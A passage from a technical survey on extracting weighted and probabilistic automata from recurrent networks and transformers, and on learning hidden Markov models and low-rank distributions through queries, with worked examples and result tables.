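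They tested the method on LSTMs trained to imitate random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states, whose outputs lay between 0 and 1. With *e* = 0.05 and *M* = 5, the mean squared error was 0.00044, or a typical error of about 0.02. Extraction took 6,394 seconds on average. A plain breadth-first search took about as long and had a slightly lower mean squared error, 0.00042, so the hidden vectors gave no clear advantage here.

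They helped more when the training data left out some kinds of string. In a second set of networks, every training string kept all occurrences of a symbol together, as in `aabccc`. The search with *M* = 2 was the most accurate overall on these networks. Okudono and colleagues suggest that a small *M* keeps the learner away from strings like `aba`, on which the network's behaviour is arbitrary because the training data contained nothing similar.

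The extracted automata ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks, even though only the networks used a graphics processor. The extracted automata were usually a few times larger than the original ones. In the first set of experiments, they had 38 states on average when the originals had 20 states and 15 symbols.

Okudono and colleagues also tried a function that no weighted automaton can compute. The function assigns a string of digits and brackets the value 0 if the brackets don't balance and 1 − (1/2)ᴺ if they do, where *N* is the nesting depth. The extracted automaton handled brackets nested up to depth 1 with *M* = 5 and up to depth 2 with *M* = 15.

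### L* with next-token probabilities

Weighted automata are nondeterministic and can produce negative values. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) instead extracts a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA). A PDFA moves from state to state like a DFA, and each state has a list of probabilities for the next token and for the end of the string, which add up to 1. Reading a token takes a table lookup instead of a matrix multiplication.

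In their version of L*, each entry in the table is the probability of the last token given everything before it. In row *u*, for example, the column `ba` contains the probability of `a` after *u*`b`. The table starts with one column for each token and one for the end of the string, so a row always includes the full next-token distribution. The entries aren't the probabilities of whole strings because these soon become too small to compare. Any sequence of 30 fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion, so any reasonable tolerance would treat all long strings as equal.

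This learner therefore queries next-token probabilities after prefixes it chooses. Later theory about copying language models assumes the same kind of access.

L* also needs a rule for when two rows count as the same. A network can produce infinitely many different next-token distributions, and comparing rows exactly would give each distribution its own state. Weiss and colleagues choose a tolerance *t* and call two rows *t-equal* if no pair of corresponding entries differs by more than *t*.

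However, *t*-equality isn't transitive. In the two-coin process, the probability of another `a` is 0.644 after `a`, 0.701 after `aa` and 0.717 after `aaa`. With *t* = 0.07, `a` is *t*-equal to `aa`, and `aa` is *t*-equal to `aaa`, but `a` isn't *t*-equal to `aaa` because their probabilities differ by 0.073. Rounding the probabilities to fixed intervals would avoid this problem, but it would separate close values that fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

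The learner therefore needs to divide the prefixes into clusters that satisfy two conditions. All the prefixes in a cluster must be *t*-equal to one another, and adding the same token to any of them must lead to the same cluster. Weiss and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Group the prefixes roughly by *t*-equality.
2. Split any cluster from which the same token leads to different clusters.
3. Split the clusters again until every pair of prefixes within a cluster is *t*-equal.
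4. Repeat step 2, because step 3 may have separated the destinations of some transitions.

Suppose counterexamples have put `a`, `aa` and `aaa` in the table and step 1 has grouped them together. Step 3 could divide them into {`a`, `aa`} and {`aaa`}. Appending `a` to `a` then gives `aa`, which is in the first cluster, but appending `a` to `aa` gives `aaa`, which is in the second. Step 4 must therefore split the first cluster, leaving three states. If step 3 had chosen {`a`} and {`aa`, `aaa`}, these transitions would not have required a further split. So the size of the automaton can depend on how the learner divides a chain of similar rows. A solution always exists, since giving every prefix its own cluster satisfies both conditions.

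Each state's next-token probabilities are an average of the network's probabilities after the prefixes in its cluster, weighted by how likely the network is to produce each prefix. Since the probabilities being averaged are all within *t* of one another, the PDFA's next-token probabilities are guaranteed to be within *t* of the network's after every prefix in the table, even if the user stops the learner early.

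The guarantee applies to each next-token prediction separately, so small errors can compound over a string. If the network gives every token in a string a probability of 0.6 and the PDFA gives it 0.5, each prediction is within a tolerance of 0.1, but after 20 tokens the string's two probabilities differ by a factor of 38. The tolerance also hides differences between rare events. With *t* = 0.1, a token that the network never produces can look the same as one that it produces 10% of the time.

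To answer an equivalence query, Weiss and colleagues sample strings from both the network and the PDFA and compare the two on every prefix. They use at most 500 samples, so accepting a PDFA shows only that larger differences are probably rare. The learner also ignores very unlikely prefixes and suffixes, because networks seldom learn that something is impossible, and these unlikely strings can create many useless states.

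The tolerance is unnecessary if the target is a finite deterministic weighted automaton and the teacher can report its weights exactly. *An L\* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (2024) covers that case. Any difference in weight counts as a counterexample, and the final automaton gives every string the same weight as the target.

### Comparison with spectral learning and n-grams

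Weiss and colleagues compared their learner with the spectral method and with n-grams, which predict the next token from only the last few. They trained LSTMs on ten problems from SPiCe, another sequence prediction competition, and on three languages that require memory of the whole string. One of these was the even-even language with probabilities added. The table shows how often each model's most likely next token differed from the network's, for some of the targets:

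| Target | L* with tolerance | Spectral | n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPiCe 0 | 8.4% | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| SPiCe 1 | 9.3% | 31.9% | 33.7% |
| SPiCe 2 | 8.0% | 26.3% | 27.8% |
| SPiCe 4 (letters in English verbs) | 30.1% | 45.3% | 9.9% |
| SPiCe 9 | 50.3% | 30.3% | 12.3% |
| SPiCe 14 | 44.2% | 53.1% | 7.9% |
| cycle of nine states | 0% | 0% | 12.9% |
| even-even with probabilities | 0% | 0% | 18.9% |

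The L* learner beat the spectral method on eight of the ten SPiCe problems, but n-grams beat both on six. The n-grams benefited from five million samples, and in many real sequences most of the useful information is in the last few tokens. N-grams fail on the even-even language because no fixed number of recent tokens is enough to determine whether the total number of `a`'s is even. On this language, L* found the correct four states, while the best spectral automaton had 44 states.

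Weiss and colleagues capped the learner's table at 5,000 prefixes. On the English verbs the PDFA had 4,999 states, so the learner had merged almost none of its prefixes when it stopped. The learner never reached equivalence on most of the SPiCe problems. The exception was SPiCe 1, where it accepted a PDFA with a single state at *t* = 0.1. That PDFA was wrong 37.6% of the time. Reducing *t* to 0.05 gave a PDFA with 152 states and the 9.3% error rate shown in the results table. Weiss and colleagues recommend starting with a large tolerance and reducing it if the learner accepts too soon.

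### States from the network's decisions

Query learning becomes slow when there are many symbols, as in natural language. In *Decision-Guided Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2021) instead cluster the hidden vectors and make each cluster a state, as earlier methods did. They count how often each symbol leads from one cluster to another and use these frequencies as weights, whereas the earlier methods kept only the most frequent transition for each symbol.

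To choose the number of clusters, they count the kinds of decision that the network makes. Two decisions are of the same kind if they have the same few most likely labels and each label's probability falls in the same range. For instance, a network that reads an image of a digit row by row may at some point give 7 a probability of 0.52 and 1 a probability of 0.41. If the ranges are 0.25 wide, a probability of 0.6 for 7 and 0.3 for 1 counts as the same kind of decision.

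Clustering loses some information about what came earlier. Zhang and colleagues restore part of it by combining each state with the state before it, much as an n-gram model uses several recent tokens. Clustering can use the network's output probabilities instead of its hidden vectors, so the method also works on a network whose internals are secret.

The extracted automaton can show how single words affect a classification. In a 42-state automaton extracted from a news classifier, the word "health" in one headline moves most of the weight to two states. One of these gives the label "health" a probability of 94%, and reading the word "health" again never leads out of that state.

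On the ten SPiCe problems, the L* learner had an average NDCG of 0.73 and took 427 seconds on average. Clustering averaged 0.79 in 54 seconds, and clustering with combined states averaged 0.81 in 342 seconds. The L* learner still ranked tokens better on SPiCe 1, 2 and 3. Zhang and colleagues' table doesn't include n-grams, but n-grams had scored best on six of the problems in the earlier study, and on all six their NDCG in that study was higher than that of either clustering method in Zhang and colleagues' table. This comparison is only approximate because the two studies trained their networks separately.

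Large vocabularies are also difficult for clustering. Every word needs its own transition matrix, so 42 states and 10,000 words give 420,000 rows to estimate, many of them for combinations that never occur in the data. *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (Wei, Zhang and Sun, 2022) starts from the same trade-off, that query learning doesn't scale and clustering isn't precise enough. A follow-up, *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), proposes a way to fill in the transitions missing from the data.

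### Making an extracted automaton smaller

An extracted automaton may have too many states to read. Exact minimization removes only states that don't affect the automaton's output, and nearly every state in an automaton fitted to a network affects it slightly. In their work on a canonical form, Balle and colleagues therefore study *approximate minimization*, in which the user chooses a smaller number of states and accepts some error.

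One method shrinks a weighted automaton by first computing the singular value decomposition of its whole infinite Hankel matrix, which is possible because the automaton's finite list of weights determines every entry. The method then changes coordinates so that each state corresponds to one singular value, and deletes the states with the smallest ones. It requires the absolute values of the automaton's outputs to have a finite sum over all strings, which is true of any probability distribution over strings.

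For example, suppose a source produces a string of `a`'s. It is equally likely to be one that stops with probability 0.5 at each step or one that stops with probability 0.4. The exact automaton has two states, and the singular values are 0.643 and 0.0033. Deleting the second state leaves an automaton that gives *k* `a`'s the value 0.449 × 0.548ᵏ:

| Number of `a`'s | Exact probability | One-state automaton |
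|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.449 |
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.246 |
| 2 | 0.1345 | 0.1351 |
| 10 | 0.00145 | 0.00110 |

The values are close for short strings, but for ten `a`'s the result is 24% too low. The values over all strings add up to 0.995 instead of 1, so the smaller machine no longer defines a probability distribution.

The infinite matrix includes every string, unlike the finite block in spectral learning. Balle and colleagues proved bounds on the error between the smaller automaton and the larger one, but any error from the original extraction remains.

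### What each method needs and returns

| Method | Access | Output | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayache and colleagues | values of chosen strings | weighted automaton of a chosen rank, possibly with negative values | exact only if the network's function has finite rank and the block captures all of it |
| Okudono and colleagues | values of chosen strings and hidden vectors | weighted automaton | every counterexample is genuine, but the search may not end |
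| Weiss and colleagues | next-token probabilities after chosen prefixes | PDFA | within *t* after every prefix in the table, and probably after most others |
| Zhang and colleagues | input strings, with hidden vectors or output probabilities at each step | weighted automaton with frequencies as weights | measured agreement on test strings |
| Balle and colleagues | weights of an existing automaton | smaller weighted automaton | bounded error relative to that automaton |

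*SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata* (2026) uses constraint solvers to learn weighted automata, much as Laumen and colleagues did for DFAs. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues apply weighted automata to transformers, aiming to verify large language models.

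## Does automaton extraction work on transformers?

Current language models are transformers, which process all the symbols of a string together. Extraction methods that need only a network's outputs work on transformers unchanged. Methods that sort hidden vectors into states need adapting, because a transformer doesn't carry a fixed-size state from one symbol to the next.

### What takes the place of the hidden state

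A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every position in the string by *attention*. It turns the old vector at each position *i* into three others: a query *qᵢ*, a key *kᵢ* and a value *vᵢ*. The new vector at position *n* is an average of the values, with more weight on positions whose keys match the query *qₙ*:

*hₙ* = Σ *vᵢ* exp(*qₙ*·*kᵢ*) / Σ exp(*qₙ*·*kᵢ*).

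In a language model, both sums run over the positions from 1 to *n*. To read another symbol, the model needs the keys and values of all earlier symbols, so its memory grows with the length of the string.

Two prefixes can therefore have the same final vector in a transformer and still behave differently when the same symbols are appended to both, which can't happen in an RNN. Suppose a one-layer transformer attends only to `b`'s when the last symbol is `b`, but attends to `c`'s when the last symbol is `a`. Its final vectors for `bb` and `cb` are practically the same. If we append an `a` to each, the final vectors differ, because `cba` contains a `c` and `bba` doesn't.

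*TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in extracting simple models from trained networks. Only one of its two baseline methods works on transformers. The first method clusters an RNN's hidden vectors, then starts the network from the centre of each cluster and feeds it every symbol, but a transformer can't be started from such a centre. The second, a spectral method, uses only the values the model assigns to chosen strings, so it works on any language model.

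### Extraction from answers alone

The contest had 21 target networks, two of them transformers. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes the winning method, which used active learning and conformance tests.

The first transformer classified strings over an alphabet of 64 symbols. It had one layer and used vectors of 12 numbers, because the organisers had picked the smallest transformer with an error rate below 2%. Muškardin and colleagues found that it behaved like a DFA with two states.

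The second model had eight layers with vectors of 256 numbers and an alphabet of 33 symbols. Its training data were the English verbs from the earlier SPiCe experiments. Muškardin and colleagues sorted its outputs into 20 intervals and learned a Moore machine whose states output these intervals. They stopped after 200 rounds, when the machine had 1,412 states. The mean squared error was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, or a typical error of 0.00035. This may be less impressive than it looks, because if the outputs are probabilities of whole strings, as the track's name "density estimation" suggests, most of them are tiny, and a machine that always outputs 0 could also have a small error.

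### Moore machines from one-layer transformers

*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) adapts the 2018 search through an RNN's hidden vectors to transformers. In place of a hidden vector, it uses the vector from which the transformer computes its output after reading the whole string. Adriaensen and Maene argue that this vector can be used because a transformer that has learned a regular language must work out the automaton's state directly from the whole string.

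They trained one-layer transformers with vectors of 16 numbers on 10,000 strings of 32 symbols, three times for each of seven languages over 0 and 1. In the grid languages, each symbol is a step left or right along a row of squares, and a step past the end has no effect. In the bracket languages, 0 opens a bracket and 1 closes it. The largest target has four states. The extraction had a limit of 30 seconds, and the test strings had 100 symbols:

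| Language | Transformer's accuracy on the last ten symbols | Extracted machine's agreement with the transformer there | Runs that found the exact target |
|---|---|---|---|
| only 1s | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| starts with 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 3 |
| grid with two squares | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| grid with three squares | 95.0% | 95.0% | 3 of 3 |
| brackets to depth 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 3 of 3 |
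| brackets to depth 2 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| odd number of 1s | 45.8% | 49.6% | 2 of 3 |

Adriaensen and Maene conclude that the method finds the right automaton whenever the transformer has learned the language. The last row shows that it can also find the right automaton when the transformer has not learned the language. The transformers for odd numbers of 1s made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average and did no better than guessing at the end of long strings. Yet in two of the three runs, the search accepted the correct two-state machine within a quarter of a second. The search reaches each group of vectors through a short string, and these transformers were right on short strings. Someone who saw only the extracted machine would wrongly conclude that the transformer can count modulo 2.

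The training task also made extraction easier. The transformers learned to predict the target automaton's state after every symbol, not just whether to accept. Their final vectors therefore had to separate the states. Each query also returned a state, so L* could distinguish the states using only the empty suffix. Extraction from a classifier that only accepts or rejects has neither advantage.

Extraction revealed more when the training data contained only accepted strings. The transformers for "only 1s" then got all of the last ten predictions wrong, and the extracted machines reproduced these predictions perfectly. The machines lacked the state for rejected strings, which the transformers had never seen in training. A common test score can hide this gap because it counts a string as accepted only if the network predicts that each of its symbols is allowed, so predictions after the first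 forbidden symbol don't affect the score.

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, instead train a recurrent model to imitate the transformer and then run the RNN method on the recurrent model. Adriaensen and Maene object that the extracted states then correspond to the recurrent model's vectors, not the transformer's.

### Nested brackets

In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine extract *visibly pushdown grammars* from a network's accept-or-reject answers. Like the stack automata mentioned earlier, these grammars can describe brackets nested to any depth.

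They represent a string as a tree in which each opening bracket has two branches. The left branch holds everything up to the matching closing bracket, and the right branch holds the rest, starting with that closing bracket. The learner is a version of L* for tree automata, which compute each node's state from its symbol and the states of its branches, working from the leaves upward.

Some trees break the matching rule and spell out unbalanced strings such as `(()`. An earlier method for RNNs, called VPL*, answered "no" for all these trees without running the network. Da Silva and Yovine do run the network on unbalanced strings, and count how many it accepts:

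| Target | Queries on unbalanced strings | Target accepted | States in the tree automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 visibly pushdown languages | 24,228 in total | 0 | 1 to 4 |
| accepts every string | 33,478 | 33,478 | 21 |
| balanced brackets, or one extra `)` followed by balanced brackets | 8,576 | 1,777 | 12 |
| transformer trained on balanced brackets | 12,001 | 9,535 | 53 |

Applied to the transformer, the VPL* rule produced exactly the two-rule grammar for balanced brackets. But every balanced string belongs to this language, so a network that accepted everything would give the same grammar. The transformer accepted 79% of the unbalanced strings in the learner's queries, about as many with extra opening brackets as with extra closing ones. The 79% isn't an estimate of its error rate on unbalanced strings in general, because the strings came from the learner's own search.

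The number of states is also hard to interpret. The learner still rejects a tree that spells a balanced string in the wrong shape, because a correctly shaped tree already covers that string. No finite tree automaton can apply this rule exactly, because it would have to compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets without limit. The learned automaton is therefore only an approximation that passed the random tests, which is why it has 21 states for a target that accepts everything.

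The statistical guarantee is weaker for the transformer than for the other targets, because each query takes longer. Da Silva and Yovine allowed an error rate of 5% on random trees and a 5% chance of exceeding it, instead of 0.5% for each. By the formula from the section on random tests, the first test then needs 74 trees instead of 1,199. They also tried a second transformer, whose positions attend only to earlier ones. It rejected every non-empty string in their sample, so they could extract only a one-state automaton.

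### GPT-2 with restricted output

*Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) extracts probabilistic automata (PDFAs) from the language model GPT-2. To avoid handling GPT-2's large vocabulary, it combines the model with a guiding automaton that lists the symbols allowed at each step. All other symbols get probability 0, and the probabilities of the allowed symbols are rescaled to sum to 1. A sampling rule can restrict the output further, for example to the two most likely symbols.

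The many zero probabilities require a new definition of equivalence. Two possible prefixes are equivalent if their next-symbol distributions agree after every continuation that is possible for both. The learner never queries impossible continuations. On random PDFAs with 1,000 states and mostly zero probabilities, skipping them made the learner about 24 times faster.

In one experiment, GPT-2 completed "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in" with one of ten fields, and the sampling rule kept the top two. The result depended on how the software split words into tokens:

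| Start of sentence | Fields tokenized with a leading space | Fields tokenized without one |
|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 57%, engineering 43% | art 72%, math 28% |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 65%, business 35% | art 80%, engineering 20% |

"Medicine" is a single token when it includes the space before it, but without the space it becomes "med", "ic" and "ine", and its probability is the product of three predictions. So an automaton can copy the restricted model faithfully and still misrepresent GPT-2's bias.

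In another experiment, GPT-2 generated decimal numbers between 0 and 1. Carrasco and colleagues first restricted it to the ten digits, compared 10,000 samples from the model with 10,000 from the PDFA, and found no statistically significant difference. They then allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens and gave the learner 300 seconds. The PDFA still matched GPT-2's distribution over ten equal intervals, but tests with 20 intervals or on the exact values showed clear differences.

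The theory behind this method also requires the language model to be regular, meaning that its prefixes fall into finitely many classes. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, give an algorithm that finds the smallest automaton of this kind for any regular language model, but GPT-2 is not guaranteed to be regular.

### From one attention layer to a weighted automaton

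In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal and colleagues propose rewriting a one-layer transformer as an RNN, then turning the RNN into a weighted automaton by spectral learning.

The first step computes the attention average with running totals. The RNN reads the keys and values one at a time and updates the numerator and denominator of the formula for *hₙ*. (The published output formula mistakenly divides by the denominator twice, but this is easy to correct.) However, every term contains *qₙ*, the query of the last symbol, so the RNN needs *qₙ* before it reads the first key.

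For example, let `a` have key 1 and value 1, and let `b` have key 0 and value 0. The query of `a` is 0, so when `a` comes last, every symbol has weight 1. The query of `b` is ln 3, so when `b` comes last, each `a` has weight 3 and each `b` has weight 1. On `ab`, the weighted values sum to 3 and the weights sum to 4, so the output is 3/4. If the next symbol is `a`, the correct output for `aba` is 2/3, but continuing from those totals gives 4/5. The RNN has to start again from the beginning with the new query, so its vector is not a state that can be used at every position.

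An RNN can solve this problem for a single layer without positional information, the case Agarwal and colleagues define. The query there depends only on the last symbol, so the RNN can keep separate totals for every symbol that might come last, which means 50,000 sets of totals for 50,000 tokens. From the second layer on, the query also depends on earlier symbols, and no fixed list covers all the possibilities.

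The second step doesn't depend on the RNN, since the transformer can supply the value of every string. But the resulting automaton is usually only an approximation. In the example, a prefix of *i* `b`'s followed by a suffix of *j* `b`'s and an `a` has the value 1/(*i* + *j* + 1). These values form the Hilbert matrix, whose rows are linearly independent at every size, so the Hankel matrix has infinite rank and no weighted automaton computes the function exactly. A small one may still approximate it well, because the singular values fall quickly. Those of the first 3 × 3 block are about 1.41, 0.12 and 0.003.

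### The cost of a large vocabulary

Agarwal and colleagues use all strings of up to θ symbols as both prefixes and suffixes. With two symbols and θ = 5, there are 63 such strings, and the block has 3,969 entries. With 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, and θ = 2, the number of strings is

1 + 50,000 + 50,000² ≈ 2.5 × 10⁹,

and the block has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Nearly all of them belong to different strings of four tokens. A computer that evaluated a million strings per second would need about 200,000 years to fill the block, and the shifted blocks together have another 50,000 times as many entries. Even if the block had low rank, their theorem would guarantee exact values only for strings of up to two tokens. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this exponential cost and say it has kept them from trying the method on real transformers.

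Choosing fewer prefixes and suffixes helps, but the number of cells still grows with the vocabulary. With 800 of each, as in the earlier example for RNNs, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens requires 32 billion cells. L* has a similar problem, because a machine with 100 states and 50,000 tokens has five million transitions, and the learner needs at least one query to learn where each one leads.

Researchers have extracted automata from transformers without restricting their output only for alphabets of at most 64 symbols, and the transformer with 64 symbols behaved like a two-state machine. The largest set of tokens used from a real language model was its 994 numeric tokens, and the extracted automaton was only partly accurate. None of these studies extracts an automaton from a language model over its whole vocabulary, measures how well such an automaton would predict ordinary text, or shows that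 a full-scale model has few enough states for extraction to succeed. Theoretical work on copying language models therefore relies on other kinds of simple structure, such as a low rank in the model's logits.

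## How does L* extend to learning a probability distribution through queries?

Extraction from networks that output probabilities comes with limited guarantees. For example, Weiss and colleagues' PDFA is certain to be accurate only after the prefixes in the learner's table. In *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*, Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) asked whether a learner that chooses its own prefixes can provably copy a whole distribution over strings in polynomial time. They describe their algorithms as generalisations of L*. They were motivated partly by noisy parity, a problem that is easy with queries but seems intractable without them.

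### Noisy parity

Each string has 20 random bits followed by a label. The label depends on a secret set of positions, for instance 3, 7 and 12. It is 1 if an odd number of the bits at these positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. Noise then flips the label with probability α, here 0.1. The learner has to find the secret positions.

Without noise, random samples would be enough. Each sample is an equation with 20 unknowns in arithmetic modulo 2, and a learner can solve a few dozen such equations by elimination. But elimination adds equations together, and with noise each addition makes the result less reliable. The sum of ten equations is correct with probability (1 + 0.8¹⁰)/2, or about 55%, only slightly better than guessing.

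A learner could still find the secret positions from noisy samples by trying every set of positions, because the correct set predicts 90% of the labels and any other set about 50%. With 20 positions there are about a million sets, which a computer can handle, but with 100 there are more than 10³⁰. There is no obvious way to narrow the search, because the label is independent of any group of bits that leaves out even one secret position. If there are three or more secret positions, the frequencies of pairs and triples of symbols match those of fair coin tosses, so Hsu and colleagues' spectral method learns nothing from them. Mossel and Roch's hardness result for HMMs also relies on the belief that no efficient learner can solve this problem from random samples.

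Now suppose the learner can choose the 20 bits and ask for the label. It sets the first bit to 1 and all the others to 0. If the first position is in the secret set, the label is 1 with probability 90%; otherwise it is 0 with probability 90%. The learner repeats the query 25 times, takes the majority label, and does the same for each other position.

This takes 500 queries. A majority is wrong only if noise flips at least 13 of the 25 labels, which happens about once in six million. The chance of any error in the 20 positions is therefore about three in a million, and even 11 queries per position would keep it below 1%. For 100 positions, the learner needs 2,500 queries instead of a search through 10³⁰ sets. The strings that make this possible contain exactly one 1, and random samples rarely include them. They make up about one in 52,000 strings of 20 bits and about one in 10²⁸ strings of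 100 bits.

Kakade and colleagues note that this solution is tailored to noisy parity. They wanted a method that would work for HMMs in general.

### Two ways to query a distribution

Let all strings have the same length *T*. If a prefix *h* has *t* symbols, a future *f* consists of the remaining *T* − *t* symbols, and Pr[*f*|*h*] is the probability that *f* follows *h*. Kakade and colleagues define two kinds of access:

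- With the *exact conditional probability oracle*, the learner chooses *h* and *f* and receives the number Pr[*f*|*h*]. It can also draw random strings from the distribution.
- With the *conditional sampling oracle*, the learner chooses only *h* and receives a random future, which is *f* with probability Pr[*f*|*h*]. Each answer is independent of the earlier ones.

A language model that reports the probability of every next token gives the first kind of access, because the learner can multiply the probabilities along *f*. A service that returns only generated text gives the second kind. So does a human annotator who completes a prompt, if the annotator is representative of the people whose writing the model should imitate. Kakade and colleagues had this application in mind.

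The learner has to produce a copy whose *total variation distance* from the target is at most *e*. This distance is half the sum, over all strings, of the absolute difference between the probabilities that the copy and the target give the string. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of strings. For noisy parity with α = 0.1, a model that treats the label as a fair coin is 0.4 from the target.

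There are 2ᵀ strings of T bits, so the learner can't list all their probabilities. It needs a compact machine that computes them, and such a machine exists if the distribution has low rank.

### The rank of a distribution

For each length *t*, a table has a row for every prefix of *t* symbols and a column for every future of up to *T* − *t* symbols. The entry in row *h* and column *f* is Pr[*f*|*h*]. A distribution has rank *r* if every table has rank at most *r*. The tables resemble the Hankel matrix, except that each prefix length has its own table and each row is divided by the probability of its prefix.

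*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) describes the definition in terms of memory. If the rank is *r*, *r* numbers can hold everything about a prefix that matters for the future, and the probability of each future is a linear function of those numbers.

An HMM with *S* hidden states has rank at most *S*. Once the hidden state after the prefix is known, the prefix gives no further information about the future. So the probability of a future is an average over the possible states:

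Pr[*f*|*h*] = Σₛ Pr[state *s*|*h*] × Pr[*f*|state *s*].

The second factor doesn't depend on the prefix, so every row of the table is a linear combination of the same *S* rows, one for each hidden state. The rank therefore can't exceed *S*.

In the earlier example with two loaded coins, the next toss after `aaa` uses the first coin with probability 0.86. The row of `aaa` is therefore 0.86 times the row for the first coin plus 0.14 times the row for the second. Other prefixes change only these two multipliers.

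The rank can be much smaller than the number of hidden states. Kakade and colleagues construct an HMM with 4*T* states for noisy parity on strings of *T* symbols, or 84 states when *T* is 21. Each state records the position, the current bit and whether the number of 1s at the secret positions so far is odd. But prefixes of the same length have only two possible rows, one for an odd count and one for an even count, so the rank is at most 2.

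Other distributions are simple to describe but have a very high rank, such as 20 random bits followed by an exact copy of them. Each of the 2²⁰ possible first halves determines a different second half, so their rows are linearly independent and the rank is more than a million.

The definition needs a convention for prefixes with probability 0. The joint distribution doesn't determine what should follow such a prefix, and different choices can give different ranks. Kakade and colleagues therefore treat the conditional probabilities as part of the distribution's definition. A language model provides them because it computes next-token probabilities for any prefix.

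### Learning from exact probabilities

The first algorithm by Kakade and colleagues uses the exact oracle. They present it for strings of bits. For each length *t*, the learner keeps a list of *representative prefixes* and an equally long list of *test futures*. The block *Hₜ* contains Pr[λ|*b*] for each representative prefix *b* and test future λ, and the learner keeps its rows linearly independent. The algorithm works as follows:

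1. For each length, start with the prefix of all zeros as the only representative. The only test future is a single symbol that has a positive probability after this prefix.
2. For each length *t* and symbol *s*, find a matrix *Mₜ*(*s*) that satisfies *Mₜ*(*s*) *Hₜ*₊₁ = *Hₜ*(*s*). The block *Hₜ*(*s*) contains Pr[*s*λ|*b*] for each representative *b* of length *t* and each test future λ for length *t* + 1.
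3. Draw random strings of every length from the target. For each string *x* and each test future λ for its length, compare the true probability of *x*λ with the learner's prediction.
4. If a prediction is wrong, use *x* to add one representative prefix and one test future at one length, and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

To make a prediction, the learner starts with the number 1 and multiplies it by the matrix for each symbol of *x*. The resulting vector contains the multipliers for building the row of *x* from the rows of the representatives, all scaled by the probability of *x*. The learner then multiplies this vector by the column for λ in *Hₜ*.

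The equation in step 2, like the Hankel matrix, relies on the fact that one string can be cut in two places. The string *bs*λ is the prefix *b* followed by the future *s*λ, and also the prefix *bs* followed by the future λ. The matrix therefore expresses what follows *bs* in terms of the representatives one symbol longer. Once the representatives at every length generate all the other rows, the matrices give every string its correct probability. For bits, there are 2*T* matrices, each with at most *r* rows and *r* columns. With *r* = 10 and *T* = 100, that is at most 20,000 numbers instead of 2¹⁰⁰ probabilities.

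A weighted automaton has one matrix per symbol, but here each position has its own matrix for each symbol. This is useful for noisy parity, for example, because reading a 1 changes the parity only at secret positions.

### A complete run

Take noisy parity with two bits and a label, and suppose both positions are secret. The label is then 1 with probability 90% if exactly one bit is 1, and with probability 10% otherwise. The learner starts with the representatives `0` and `00` and uses `0` as the test future everywhere.

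With one representative per length, the learner can't represent any influence of the first bit on the label. It gives `100` a probability of 0.225, the same as `000`, but the true value is 0.025. So `10` is a counterexample. The prediction after the first bit was still correct, since the learner gave `10` a probability of 0.25, and the error appeared with the second bit. The learner therefore adds the prefix `1`. The new test future is the second bit followed by the test that failed, which gives `00`. The block for length 1 is now:

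| Prefix | `0` | `00` |
|---|---|---|
| `0` | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| `1` | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The old test can't distinguish the two prefixes, but the new one can.

In the second round, every prediction for two bits followed by a 0 is correct. But at length 2 the learner still has only the representative `00`, after which the label is 0 nine times out of ten. It has to use the same ratio after `10`, so it gives `101` a probability of 0.003 instead of 0.225. The counterexample `101` adds the prefix `10` and the test future `1`:

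| Prefix | `0` | `1` |
|---|---|---|
| `00` | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| `10` | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the third round, solving for the second bit's matrices gives

*M*₁(`0`) = [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.5]] and *M*₁(`1`) = [[0, 0.5], [0.5, 0]].

Both matrices halve the vector, because each bit has probability 1/2. The matrix for `1` also swaps the vector's two entries. Together, the matrices form the two-state machine that tracks whether the number of 1s is odd. If the second position were not secret, neither matrix would swap the entries. All predictions are now correct, and the learner stops after three rounds.

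### Why each counterexample raises the rank

As in the learner for weighted automata, a counterexample *x* has a prefix *b* after which all the predictions are correct. After the next symbol, *s*, the prediction for some test future λ is wrong. The learner adds *b* as a representative and *s*λ as a test future.

Let *b*₁, …, *bₙ* be the old representatives with the same length as *b*, and let *c* be the learner's vector after *b*, divided by the probability of *b*. Since the predictions after *b* are correct, the entries of *c* are the only multipliers that combine the old rows into the row of *b* on the old columns. By the equation in step 2, these multipliers give Σᵢ *cᵢ* Pr[*s*λ|*bᵢ*] in the new column. This is the learner's prediction for *s*λ after *b*, which is wrong. The new row is therefore linearly independent of the old ones, and the rank of the block goes up by one.

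Each block has rank at most *r*, and there is one block for each length, so the learner needs at most *rT* rounds. This bound is 6 for the example with two bits and a label, and 42 for 20 bits and a label.

### What the random tests guarantee

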